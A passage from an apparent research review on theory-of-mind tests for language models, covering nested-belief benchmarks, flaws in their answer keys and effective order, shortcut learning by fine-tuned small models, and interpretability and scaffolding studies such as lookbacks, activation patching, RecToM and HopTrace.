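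Street and colleagues got the more optimistic result with MoToMQA. They wrote seven new stories of about 200 words, each with ten statements about mental states and ten about plain facts. Half of the statements were true. They collected 29,259 responses from people in Britain, each of whom read one story and judged one statement. On the mental-state statements, GPT-4 scored 89%, Flan-PaLM 84% and people 90%. On the statements Street and colleagues label sixth-order, GPT-4 scored 93% and people 82%.

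GPT-4's lead over adults at that level was not statistically significant, though the abstract says that GPT-4 exceeds them. Each level has only 14 statements, which Street and colleagues presented in four ways, and GPT-4 led by 6 answers out of 56. At the fifth level, people did significantly better than GPT-4, scoring 98% against 82%.

Street and colleagues used the majority's answer to each statement to calculate the human score, so it describes a group more than a typical adult. About 52 people judged each statement in each of the four conditions. If each person had a 65% chance of being right, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. A human score of 82% therefore means that most people disagreed with the official answer to a few statements. They may have lost track of the layers, or those statements may have more than one reading.

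Street and colleagues also tested PaLM and its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM. PaLM got 59% of the mental-state statements right, 25 percentage points less than Flan-PaLM. This gap is weak evidence that tuning adds theory of mind, because PaLM also did worse on the factual statements, getting 60% right compared with Flan-PaLM's 94%. PaLM also answered "true" 73% of the time when "true" came first in the question, and 47% when "false" came first. It evidently had trouble with true-or-false questions in general, so its mental-state score is a poor guide to what it had learned about minds from text.

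Street and colleagues warn that true-or-false judgements may not carry over to conversation, and say they did not study how the models reached their answers.

### Small changes to familiar stories

Other researchers were already altering the stories to check how models reached their answers. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made eight small changes to two first-order stories that GPT-3.5 had passed. One story is about Sam and a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 gave a 95% probability that Sam believes it is full of chocolate. The figure was 98% when Sam could not read, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself.

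In the other story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves. Mark moves the cat to a box and then leaves too. GPT-3.5 gave "basket" a 99% probability as the completion of "Mark thinks that the cat is in the", although Mark had put the cat in the box himself. The model seems to have learned that people in such stories look in the wrong place. A failure to understand that plastic can be transparent can't explain this mistake.

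Ullman argues that one failure like this can outweigh many successes, just as a failure on 213 × 261 would suggest that a machine had only memorised the answers to smaller multiplications. That is a good reason to doubt that GPT-3.5 had a general method. But Ullman chose his cases by hand and gives one example of each, so they show that the model can fail, but not how often. One of the errors he first reported also depended on a stray double space in the prompt.

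*Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023) takes its name from a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's movements. Street and colleagues cite the paper as showing that models can pass theory-of-mind tasks by exploiting statistical shortcuts.

Some of the failures come from missing common sense. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-container story a little at a time to find out where models went wrong. The models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. According to the review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), spelling out such implications removes many of the errors on Ullman's stories. The same review reports that large models such as GPT-4 pass the original second-order Sally-Anne test but don't always pass reworded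 versions. Missing common sense is a less obvious explanation for those failures.

Newer models may have been trained on Ullman's stories, so de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote a new story for each of his changes. They gave these and older tests, including second-order ones, to models with a reasoning mode, such as GPT-5 and Claude. These models handled changes to the wording and the story consistently better. De Haan and colleagues think that reasoning helps a model more reliably find solutions it could already reach, and doubt that it adds a new kind of reasoning about minds. Claude was the only model whose reasoning they could switch off completely, so most of their comparisons are between models that also differ in other ways.

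In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o logically identical questions in two different settings. In the first, Jason stands next to a box, with a basket about 50 steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both, and Jason has beliefs about their contents and likes at least one of the fruits. GPT-4o predicted which container he would open in all 243 combinations of beliefs, likes and contents. Its predictions agreed best with a rule-based model of human reasoning that weighs beliefs, desires and effort. In the second setting, someone at a film festival chooses between a film that starts in 5 minutes and one that starts in 90.

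If GPT-4o used one general theory, its answers in the two settings should match. The correlation was only 0.48 for predicted actions and 0.18 for inferences about what someone liked, but 0.78 for inferences about what someone believed. Beliefs therefore carried over better than the paper's title suggests. The beliefs and desires GPT-4o inferred to explain an action also did not always lead it to predict that action.

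Muchovej and colleagues expected correlations close to 1, which is a strict standard. In the fruit setting, the rule-based model's answer is "box" 85% of the time, so the correlation depends mostly on the other 15%. Someone willing to walk 50 steps for an orange might also be unwilling to wait an extra 85 minutes for a romance. The study tests one model, a version from May 2024, and includes no nested beliefs. A researcher could easily extend the method to nested beliefs by asking what Carol thinks Ben thinks, then what Carol expects Ben to do, and checking whether the two answers are consistent.

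### How deep the questions really go

In October 2026, You and colleagues used their measure of effective order, which counts events instead of belief verbs, to find how many layers HI-TOM and MoToMQA really test. For HI-TOM, they worked from the script's record of who did what, so mistakes in the answer key could not affect the count.

Of HI-TOM's 120 fourth-order questions, 3 (2.5%) have full effective order, and one or two events are enough to settle 89 of the 120. The average effective order rises only from 1.40 for second-order questions to 2.07 for fourth-order ones. Tests that stop at the second order have the same weakness. Full effective order occurs in 36% of ToMi's second-order questions and 7% of ExploreToM's second-order questions about locations.

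In 85% of HI-TOM's fourth-order questions, the correct answer matches either the object's real location or the answer for a shallower chain of beliefs, so a model that skips a layer or two will often be right by accident. This doesn't mean that one simple rule would score 85%, because the model would still have to pick the right candidate each time from the real location and the answers for three shallower chains.

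The answer key is also inconsistent. The published data contains every question twice, once for each style of prompt, and the two copies have different official answers for 138 of the 600 questions, including 55 of the 120 fourth-order questions. Even with perfect reasoning, a respondent who gave the same answer to both copies could score at most 77% on the fourth-order questions. If He and colleagues scored the models against these labels, their finding that written steps hardly helped is unreliable too, because the two prompting styles had different answer keys.

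Unlike HI-TOM, MoToMQA has no record of events, so You et al. used a language model to mark which event settles each layer, which makes the MoToMQA results less certain. A statement that Street et al. label sixth-order has five mental-state verbs, but some are side by side rather than nested, and the longest chain of nested verbs has three or four layers.

| Published level | Layers in the chain, without the respondent | Mean effective order | GPT-4 | People |
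|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1.07 | 94.6% | 92.9% |
| 4 | 3 | 1.50 | 73.2% | 82.1% |
| 5 | 3 or 4 | 1.50 | 82.1% | 98.2% |
| 6 | 3 or 4 | 2.00 | 92.9% | 82.1% |

No statement above level three has full effective order. About half (10 of 21) of the true statements with chains of three or more layers repeat something stated outright in the story, so a reader can find the answer in a single sentence. GPT-4's 93% at level six is a good score, but it is little evidence of reasoning through five layers, because the statements depend on about two different events.

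Both GPT-4 and people did better at level five than at level four. Street and colleagues suggest that people may start to use a separate mental process for deep nesting at level five, and that GPT-4 may have learned the pattern from human text. In the audit, the two levels have the same average effective order, which is a simpler reason to expect no drop. The audit can't explain why GPT-4 improved again at level six. With 14 statements per level, a few unusually easy or confusing ones could produce any of these changes.

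### Training a model on the tests

Two groups trained small models to score highly on such tests, to find out what a high score requires. Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, used reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The model wrote out its reasoning, and the training rewarded correct final answers. After training on 900 HI-TOM questions of orders one to three, it scored 94% on fourth-order questions, which it had not been trained on, but did worse on the easier ones.

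| Accuracy on HI-TOM | 1st order | 2nd order | 3rd order | 4th order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65.8% | 48.3% | 29.2% | 34.2% |
| Trained on orders one to three | 73.3% | 77.5% | 86.7% | 94.2% |
| Trained on order four only | 35.0% | 52.5% | 73.3% | 85.8% |

Someone who reasons about beliefs should find extra layers of belief harder, or at least no easier. Sarangi and Salam conclude that the model had found a regularity in the stories that becomes more useful as the order of belief rises. They don't identify the regularity, but the way the stories are built suggests a candidate.

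In a story with one round and no misleading claims, the five characters start together and leave one at a time. The co-presence rule therefore works, and the answer is where the object was when the first of the people named in the question left. A question that names one person has a one-in-five chance of including the first character to leave, and a question that names four has a four-in-five chance. A model that always answered with the object's place at the first departure would therefore get at least 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% right at orders one to four. It would score somewhat higher in practice, because the object doesn't always move between departures.

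The model trained only on fourth-order questions scored 35%, 53%, 73% and 86%, close to that pattern. This doesn't prove that it used the rule, and stories with several rounds or false claims are more complicated. But the rule doesn't require tracking anyone's beliefs, and it would make the deepest questions the easiest.

The gains also failed to carry over to other tests. On OpenToM, whose stories were written by a language model, the HI-TOM-trained model scored 59.9%, compared with 59.2% before training. Sarangi and Salam also trained a model on FANToM, the conversation-based test. Its accuracy on false-belief questions with two answer choices rose from 27% to 92%. When it had to list everyone who knew a certain fact in similar conversations, it scored 41%, slightly worse than before training.

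Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, trained five Qwen2.5 models on ExploreToM and on HI-TOM-style questions up to the third order. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, improved from 24% to 86% on fourth-order questions. GPT-4o, a far larger model without this training, scored 46%. Supervised fine-tuning, which trained the small model only to reproduce the correct answers, did slightly better, at 88%, but it reduced the models' scores on school mathematics almost to zero.

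Most of the small models stopped explaining their answers as they improved. A model with 1.5 billion parameters shortened its responses by 88% while its HI-TOM score rose from 41% to 79%. The larger models continued to write out who had seen what. Lu and colleagues gave the reasoning of one 7-billion-parameter model to GPT-4o-mini, whose accuracy on fourth-order questions rose from 31% to 92%. Its accuracy was still 77% when they removed the concluding sentence from the reasoning. The remaining text must have contained much usable information about the characters' beliefs, unless the answer had already appeared before the conclusion.

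A model can therefore reach the same score by tracking beliefs in writing or by doing something much shorter, and you can't tell which from the score. Lu and colleagues are more positive than Sarangi and Salam about how far the gains carry over. The same 7-billion-parameter model improved from 55% to 81% on ToMi, which was not in its training data. But scripts generated the stories in both ToMi and HI-TOM, and the people in them enter, move things and leave in much the same way. Both groups' results fit with training carrying over to stories built in the same way.

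### Questions that need every layer

You et al. built their own test, HopToM, to close off these shortcuts. They first decided who would know what about whom, then checked that each layer of the question depended on a different event, and then wrote the story. The test has ten basic plots, with elements such as secret watching, lies, misunderstandings and news that arrives late. Each plot has ten versions with different names, settings and objects, and each version is written as both a narrative and a dialogue, which makes 200 texts.

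Each text has five certified questions, one for each order from one to five, all with full effective order. It also has four controls, which name as many people but can be answered more easily. In most controls, several layers depend on the same event. In the rest, the answer happens to match that of a shallower chain or another simpler question. In total, there are 1,000 certified questions and 800 controls. Respondents write their own answers, so they can't eliminate wrong options.

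The results are less impressive than they look because the 200 certified fourth-order questions cover only ten patterns of who knows what. All versions of a plot share the same pattern, so one odd plot could shift the score by up to ten percentage points.

You et al. tested GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in September 2026. The table gives the averages for the four models on certified questions.

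| Way of answering | 1st order | 2nd order | 3rd order | 4th order | 5th order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering (all texts) | 73.5% | 44.6% | 43.6% | 20.0% | 21.9% |
| Chain-of-thought prompt (narratives only) | 90.3% | 62.0% | 49.8% | 39.3% | 34.8% |
| Reasoning mode (narratives only) | not reported | not reported | not reported | 60.5% | 57.9% |

When answering directly, GPT-6 Sol got 32.5% of the fourth-order questions right, and the other models got between 14.5% and 17%. The difference in texts hardly affects the comparison, because across all orders, direct answers to certified questions were right about 40% of the time on the narratives alone and 41% on the narratives and dialogues together. Chain-of-thought prompts raised accuracy to 55%.

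Chain-of-thought prompts helped about as much at first order (17 points) as at fourth (19 points). If written reasoning helped only by adding the sequential steps that long chains need, the gain should have been clearly larger at fourth order, so part of the benefit must come from keeping better track of the story. Reasoning mode tripled the fourth-order score obtained by direct answering, and accuracy then barely fell between orders four and five. Much of the apparent inability to nest beliefs is therefore a limit on answering without working through the steps first, though even in reasoning mode the models got about four in ten of these questions wrong.

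### How much of the difficulty is nesting

The controls give a rough idea of how much the extra layers matter. With direct answering, the four models averaged 33% on certified questions of orders two to five and 40% on the controls for the narratives, which cover the same orders. Full effective order lowered their accuracy by about eight points. Most of their errors would have occurred even on the control questions, which needed only about two different events on average. The stories are evidently hard for other reasons too, such as the lies and misunderstandings in them.

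Two smaller open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, benefited more clearly from shortcuts. Some certified questions still allow one, because a question can have full effective order and still have a right answer that matches a shallower chain's answer, the real location, or the belief of the first or last person named. On certified questions of order two and above, Gemma scored 64% and Qwen3 56% when at least one of these matched, and both scored 10% when none did. Part of that gap may be because deeper questions are harder anyway. The list of shortcuts also leaves out the co-presence rule, although that rule should often give the wrong answer in plots where someone watches secretly.

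On the certified questions, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did slightly better at fifth order than at fourth, rising from 32.5% to 36% and from 16% to 21.5%. You et al. think this is because of how they arranged the events. In every certified question, the outermost layer depends on the latest event and each further layer on an earlier one. The fifth layer therefore depends on one of the first changes in the story, and a model that always names an early location has a fair chance of being right. Almost the same rule works for the story about Max's chocolate.

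People also found the questions hard. Twenty adults recruited through an online panel in China read three of the stories and typed their answers without being able to look back at the text. At fourth order, they answered 6.7% of the certified questions and 41.7% of the controls correctly. The difference agrees with what Wilson and colleagues found when they blocked partial chains for readers who could reread.

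But 6.7% is 4 answers out of 60, and other results in the pilot are hard to interpret. People scored 58% on certified questions at first and third order, but only 32% at second order. At third and fifth order, they did no better on the controls than on the certified questions. A first-order score of 58% suggests that many had forgotten what happened. The models had the whole text available, so the pilot can't show whether they are better or worse than people at nested beliefs. The pilot does show that it is unreasonable to treat 20% as a failure to reach an ordinary human standard.

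### One model, two answer formats

The low scores for direct answering also depend on the question format. You et al. made a multiple-choice version of the questions about the narratives, with seven options: the correct answer, five other places or states mentioned in the story, and "I don't know", which was never correct. Across certified questions and controls, Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 34% with open answers to 92% with options. Gemini 3 Flash rose from 34% to 44% and GPT-6 Sol from 55% to 58%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 36% to 30%.

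You et al. point out that answer options can provide clues and let a model eliminate wrong answers. That may explain Gemini's gain, but it doesn't easily explain Claude's, since the other models saw the same options and gained little or nothing. Claude may have worked through the story before choosing an option but not before writing an open answer. Or its open answers may have lost points for reasons unrelated to beliefs. It got only 69.5% of even the first-order questions right when answering directly, compared with 93% with a chain-of-thought prompt.

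On certified questions alone, Claude scored 89% when given answer options, missing 54 of 500. Even if all 54 errors were on fourth-order questions, it would have answered 46 of those 100 correctly, nearly three times its 16% rate with open answers. The 16% therefore can't be the limit of what it can work out about four nested beliefs.

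## Evidence from inside the models, and from handing the nesting to a program

Claude Opus 5.5 did far better on the same questions when it was given answer options, so a score alone doesn't reliably show what a model has worked out. Researchers can learn more by changing signals inside the network while it answers and seeing whether the answer changes, or by handing part of the task to an ordinary program and seeing which mistakes remain.

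### Reading a signal and changing it

At each layer, a transformer holds a long list of numbers for every token, called activations. To find out whether these numbers carry information about a belief, a researcher can train a probe, a simple formula that tries to read the belief off them. For a yes-or-no property, such as whether Max thinks the chocolate is in the blue cupboard, a linear probe computes

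P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*))),

where *h* is the list of activations. The researcher adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* on stories with known answers, then tries the probe on new ones.

In 2024, Zhu and colleagues used probes on two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the probes could detect the main character's belief and the true state of the world separately. The signal for the true state was fairly stable, but the signal for the belief shifted when the prompt changed in ways that should not matter. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports similar signals for a character's belief in models that process video as well as text.

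A probe can read a signal that the model doesn't use. The activations contain a lot of information about the story, so the probe, rather than the model, might work out the belief from a clue such as "Max left the room". Or the model might compute the belief but not use it to answer. Zhu and colleagues therefore also altered the belief signals. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) reports that this substantially changed the models' performance on theory-of-mind questions.

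Prakash and colleagues use a more precise version of this called activation patching. They run a model on two texts, copy the activations for certain tokens from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes. For example, if a story mentions only David and Carla, the model answers "unknown" when asked what Bob believes is in the bottle. They then copy in the activations for "Bob" from a story in which Bob fills the bottle with beer. If the answer changes to "beer", those activations carried something the model uses. Repeating this for every layer shows where the information travels.

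### How a model looks up what Bob believes

Prakash and colleagues wrote stories in which Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds, or "unknown" if that person neither filled it nor saw it filled. Some versions also state who can see whom.

| Model | No mention of who sees whom | Story states who sees whom |
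|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 95.2% | 92.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 88.3% | 97.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 96.2% | 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B (base) | 86.5% | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 28.0% | 6.1% |

Prakash and colleagues analysed the first three because only they, of the 15 models tested, exceeded 80% in both conditions. All three are instruction-tuned, so the findings are little evidence of what text prediction alone produces. The base models' low scores are also hard to interpret, because the task depends on following a list of instructions.

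The main analysis covers Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. It uses what Prakash and colleagues call lookbacks. In a lookback, the network puts one copy of a label next to some information in the story and another copy at a later token. When the two copies match, the later token retrieves the information. It does so through attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. The weight that a token gives to an earlier token *s* is proportional to

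exp(*q* · *k_s* / √*d*),

where *q* comes from the later token, *k_s* from the earlier one, and *d* is the length of these lists. Matching labels make *q* · *k_s* large.

For the question "What does Carla believe the cup contains?", the steps are as follows.

1. The network labels each person, container and drink by order of appearance. Carla is the second person, the cup the second container and coffee the second drink. The labels for the people and containers are at their own tokens in layers 20–34.
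2. In the binding lookback, copies of the labels for Carla and the cup sit at the word "coffee", beside the label "second drink" (layers 33–38). The question sends further copies to the last token of the prompt. These match, and the last token retrieves "second drink".
3. In the answer lookback, between layers 52 and 56, the last token uses "second drink" to fetch the word "coffee".

The best evidence for the third step comes from a second story in which Carla goes first and fills her cup with tea, so the correct answer is "tea", the first drink. When Prakash and colleagues copied the last token's activations from this story into the original at layers 34–52, the model's answer changed from "coffee" to "beer". Beer is wrong for both stories but is the first drink in the original, so the copied activations must have encoded something like "first drink". When they copied the activations after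 layer 56, the answer became "tea", because by then the network had retrieved the word itself.

A third lookback handles sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions". The network forms a label for this relation at the sentence (layers 10–23) and later uses it to retrieve information about Carla when the question is about Bob. Between layers 24 and 31, changing the activations at only the sentence or only the later tokens had no effect, but changing both did, as expected if two copies of the label have to match. Prakash and colleagues think the retrieved information is Carla's label, but say they can't confirm this using stories with only two characters.

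All the questions are first-order. The people in these stories lack a belief about the other container, whereas Max has a false belief. However, Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism generalizes to BigToM, a set of more natural stories that includes false beliefs. Without the sentences about who sees whom, the same lookup would answer "What did Carla put in the cup?", which isn't a question about belief.

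The visibility lookback is closer to what nested beliefs require because it distinguishes Bob watching Carla from Carla watching Bob. The co-presence rule lacks this distinction, so it fails when Carla secretly looks into the tin. But nobody has shown that the network uses the distinction to work out what Bob thinks Carla believes.

### Belief, reality and a second layer

In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) studied how language models separate what a character believes from what is true. Their texts describe a red cup that Anna believes is blue. A capable model continues "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue" and "In fact the cup is" with "red". The researchers searched the activations for small components that would change the answer when copied from another text.

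They found two kinds of component. The first holds a colour, and copying it from the other text changes the answer to that text's colour. This works about equally well whether the question is about Anna's belief or about reality, so the component does not mark the colour as a belief. The second, which they call a router, acts at the end of the question and determines which colour the model reports. Copying it can switch the answer from the colour Anna believes to the real one without bringing in a colour from the other text.

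Unlike the lookback study, much of this work used base models, including Qwen2.5-7B, so text prediction alone can lead a model to separate what a character believes from what is true. The base models did, however, need a few example completions before they reported reality correctly. Model size also mattered in a related test, in which Anna and Ben each paint the cup, Carol sees only Anna do it, and the model must give the colour Carol thinks it is. Three models with about 7 billion parameters answered reliably, but three with about 3 billion did not. Some of the smaller ones tended to give the last colour mentioned.

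A search of this kind can find a component that changes the answer when copied, even though the network doesn't normally use it. Steele and colleagues guard against this by comparing their components with random ones and checking that removing the routers disrupts ordinary answers. Their texts come from only a few templates.

In a test of second-order beliefs, Ben thinks the cup is blue, Anna knows it is red, and the model must say what colour Anna thinks Ben thinks it is. Steele and colleagues report that the model reuses the component that holds the colour but has a separate router for second-order questions. They take this to mean that the model applies the same one-level machinery again, without building one belief inside another.

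They call this result preliminary, and the task can't show much about nesting. The right answer, blue, is also Ben's own belief, so a model that ignored Anna would get it right. A text in which Anna is wrong about what Ben believes would be a better test.

### Which paragraph an answer depends on

You et al. ran intervention experiments with deeper questions, using their HopToM stories and two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. Both models answered directly, with reasoning mode off. On fourth-order questions, 75% of Gemma's wrong answers and 50% of Qwen3's would have been correct for a shallower chain of beliefs. For example, a model asked where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks the cake is might answer with where Amy thinks Ben thinks it is.

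Wrong answers can match a shallower answer by chance, which makes these percentages less striking. A fourth-order question has three shallower chains, so a random pick from the five wrong options in the multiple-choice version could repeat a shallower answer up to 60% of the time. Gemma's 75% is somewhat above that, but Qwen3's 50% is below it.

To see what the answers depended on, You et al. then blocked attention from the question and answer to one paragraph of the story and measured how far the log-probability of the model's original answer fell. The table gives the average drop in nats.

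| Answer examined | Paragraph hidden | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | The one that settles the full chain | 16.7 | 12.1 |
| Correct | One that settles a shallower chain | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Wrong, matches a shallower chain | The one that settles that shallower chain | 12.6 | 11.2 |
| Wrong, matches a shallower chain | The one that settles the full chain | 0.01 | 0.13 |

A drop of 12.1 nats divides the probability of the answer by about 180,000, so the correct answers depended heavily on the one correct paragraph. A general habit, such as preferring early locations, would not explain that. When a wrong answer matched a shallower chain, the paragraph for that chain usually had the largest effect (81% of cases for Gemma and 90% for Qwen3).

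A perfect reasoner could also show this pattern, so it does not establish that the models skip the intermediate beliefs. In the cake story, Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks the cake is in the box. Removing the paragraph in which Carol leaves and the cake goes into the tin does not change the right answer, which is still the box. An event that settles only a shallower chain of beliefs does not determine the answer to the full question, so removing it should have little effect however the reasoner works. The wrong answers are similarly ambiguous, because a model that answers "tin" must usually have read about the tin somewhere.

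The patching results are more informative about the process. You et al. used pairs of third-order questions that differ in one name, and traced how the difference reached the final token, where the model begins its answer. The information went directly from each name to the final token, at similar depths for all three names. The other names carried little of it, apart from a weak signal at the later names when the first one changed. A network that worked from the outside in might first combine Amy with Ben, then combine the result with Carol. In that case, changing "Amy" would affect the answer by changing the activations at "Ben" and "Carol".

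This looks more like gathering a list of names and finding the event that fits it than like entering one perspective after another. It would resemble the lookbacks in Llama and work whenever the network can directly find the event that settles the full chain. The results don't show whether the network also uses the order of the names, as it would have to for Carol's secret look. The network could also gather the names at the final token and work through the perspectives there in later layers. You and colleagues say their results do not rule out intermediate nested representations. The results also don't apply to reasoning mode, in which a model can write out each perspective before it answers.

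Giving the models answer options changed what they relied on. Accuracy on all the narrative questions rose from 33% to 45% for Gemma and from 25% to 37% for Qwen3. When Qwen3 answered correctly with options, hiding the deciding paragraph caused a drop of only 4 nats on average, and about 1 nat at fifth order. You et al. think the models partly eliminated wrong options. Claude's much larger gain might have a similar cause, but outside researchers can't run the same test on it because its weights are not public.

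### Four procedures for one story

Researchers can also take over part of a model's work instead of looking inside it. The cake story with Carol's secret look shows how four procedures for doing this differ. In the first event, all three friends together see the cake go into the box. In the second, Amy and Ben move it to the tin without Carol. In the third, Carol looks into the tin while Ben watches her unnoticed from the hallway. The correct answers are that Ben thinks Carol thinks the cake is in the tin, and that Carol thinks Ben thinks she thinks it is in the box.

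SimToM, the simplest of these methods, prompts the model to cut the story down to the events the characters in the question could observe, then to answer from the shortened story. The model still has to work out any remaining nesting itself.

TimeToM, as Lei and colleagues describe it, keeps only the events that all the named characters share. For Ben and Carol, those are the first and third events, if watching from the hallway counts as sharing one. The latest shared event puts the cake in the tin, which is right for the first question but wrong for the second.

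Lei and colleagues' RecToM builds one perspective inside another. For the second question, it starts with the whole story and constructs Carol's perspective, which includes her look into the tin but not Ben in the hallway. It then constructs Ben's perspective from Carol's. In Carol's version Ben missed her look, so in his perspective she last saw the cake in the box. RecToM then constructs Carol's perspective again from his and gets "box". For the first question, it starts with Ben's perspective, which includes Carol's look, and gets "tin".

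In RecToM, the language model still turns the sentences into facts, judges who could observe what and chooses the final answer, while fixed rules update the facts. A mistake about who saw what can make every later step wrong. In one failure that Lei and colleagues describe, a branch falls from a tree and the text says that Leonardo does not notice, but the model treated the fall as something he had seen.

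In HopTrace, by You and colleagues, the language model reads the story once and writes a record of each event. Braces enclose the names of people who openly share the event, and an arrow means that one side watches the other unnoticed.

| Event | Who is aware of it | Cake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {Amy, Ben, Carol} | box |
| 2 | {Amy, Ben} | tin |
| 3 | {Ben} → {Carol} | tin |

An ordinary program, the solver, then searches backwards for the latest record that fits the chain in the question. For "Ben thinks Carol thinks", the third record fits because its arrow runs from Ben to Carol, so the answer is "tin". For "Carol thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks", the third record does not fit because Carol is unaware of Ben, and the second does not fit because Carol is missing from it. The first record fits, so the answer is "box".

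The records leave out beliefs that people infer from indirect clues. The solver would answer "box" if asked only where Carol thinks Ben thinks the cake is, though most readers would expect Carol to guess that Ben helped to move it.

### What the records contribute

You et al. used GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro to compare HopTrace with three other methods on HopToM's certified questions about the narratives. The table gives the averages for the four models.

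| Method | 1st order | 2nd order | 3rd order | 4th order | 5th order | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompt | 90.3% | 62.0% | 49.8% | 39.3% | 34.8% | 55.2% |
| TimeToM | 72.5% | 67.5% | 45.8% | 48.3% | 42.5% | 55.3% |
| RecToM | 74.5% | 64.8% | 49.0% | 45.0% | 41.3% | 54.9% |
| HopTrace | 91.8% | 67.0% | 72.8% | 70.3% | 81.0% | 76.6% |

HopTrace scores no higher than TimeToM on second-order questions but nearly twice as high on fifth-order ones. Its accuracy doesn't fall steadily with depth, because each extra name only adds one more search for the program. Its errors depend on which events the model recorded wrongly. Fifth-order questions depend on one of the earliest changes in the story, which may be easier to record than the later secrets and misunderstandings.

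HopTrace also used far fewer tokens, about 4,200 per story to answer nine questions, while RecToM used about 165,000 to answer five. It still helped when the models' reasoning mode was on, averaging 83.2% at fourth order and 85.8% at fifth, more than 20 points above reasoning mode alone.

To see which parts mattered, You and colleagues removed them one at a time.

- When each record listed only who was aware of the event, without the groups and arrows, accuracy fell by 23.5 points. In the example, Ben watching Carol would look the same as Carol watching Ben.
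- When the program stepped back through each person's own beliefs, accuracy fell by 39.9 points. For "Ben thinks Carol thinks", such a program first finds when Ben last learned where the cake was, which is the second event. It then looks for Carol's latest belief up to that point and answers "box". It misses the third event because Carol's look told Ben nothing new about the cake.
- When the language model applied the solver's rules itself, accuracy fell by 20.4 points on average. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 stayed close to the full method, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash fell to 29% and 34%.

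So following the nesting through a set of records was not the main difficulty for the two stronger models. Lei and colleagues found something similar. When they replaced RecToM's fixed update rules with the language model, accuracy on HI-TOM fell by at most 1.5 points, whereas removing the explicit list of facts after each event lowered accuracy by 4 to 11 points.

You et al. also gave the solver correct records for 90 questions, nine from each of HopToM's ten plots. Accuracy rose from 73.1% to 100%. This shows that the remaining errors came from the records, but it isn't independent evidence that the solver captures nested beliefs. They used the same definition of a supporting event to build the questions and to write the solver, so a correct program should score 100%.

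The shared design probably also helps HopTrace against the other methods, since its records have a place for most of the complications in HopToM's plots. Even so, the same models that answered poorly on their own produced the records. On certified questions where none of the listed shortcuts works, Gemma's score rose from 10% with direct answering to 58% with HopTrace, and Qwen3's rose from 10% to 31%. Gemma can evidently extract much more about who watched whom than its direct answers show, at least when the prompt specifies what to write down.

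HopTrace's success shows in practice that a lookup is enough once someone has recorded who was watching whom. The version that stepped from one person's beliefs to the next did much worse. But the language model has to work out from the story who was watching whom. A predictor that kept track of these relations while reading could therefore answer questions about nested beliefs without doing anything that looks like recursion at that point.

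### Two very different scores for RecToM

Lei and colleagues report that RecToM scored 100% on Hi-ToM with GPT-5.4 and with Qwen3.5. When You and colleagues ran RecToM on the same test, it scored between 61.3% and 79.8%.

The two groups mostly used different models, but that can't explain the whole gap, because both tested Gemini 3 Flash. Its scores are below.

| Method | Lei and colleagues | You and colleagues |
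|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompt | 92.3% | 70.6% |
| TimeToM | 87.8% | 45.6% |
| RecToM | 98.5% | 67.5% |

The conflicting labels on 138 of Hi-ToM's 600 questions may account for part of the difference. If You and colleagues scored both published copies of every question, a method that gave the same answer each time could reach at most

(1,200 − 138) / 1,200 = 88.5%.

HopTrace's best score on Hi-ToM was 87.6%, just under this limit and consistent with it. But if the limit is right, the labels would explain at most 11.5 of the 31 points that RecToM lost with Gemini.

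Lei and colleagues could not have avoided the problem just by leaving out the conflicting questions, because they selected 80 questions at each order and only 72 third-order and 65 fourth-order questions have consistent labels. If their 80 were all different, at least 8 of the third-order questions and 15 of the fourth-order questions had conflicting labels. In that case, a score of 100% means the labels they used agreed with RecToM's rules every time, which is possible if they took them from one copy.

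The rest of the gap probably comes from how each group ran the models. Even with a plain chain-of-thought prompt, Gemini scored about 22 points lower in the later study, so most of RecToM's 31-point loss may have little to do with RecToM. Lei and colleagues ran Gemini at its default high reasoning effort, while You and colleagues did not request extended thinking in their main runs. Lei and colleagues found that reasoning effort made little difference to RecToM, which still scored 97.3% at the low setting, but they did not test it with reasoning switched off. You and colleagues also adapted the prompts. Methods that pass results through many prompts are sensitive to such changes, and TimeToM, another such method, lost even more than RecToM.

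To measure how much each of these factors matters, one could run Lei and colleagues' released code on all 600 questions, with one corrected answer key and the same reasoning settings. Even a confirmed score of 100% would be weak evidence about deep nesting, because hardly any of Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions have full effective order.

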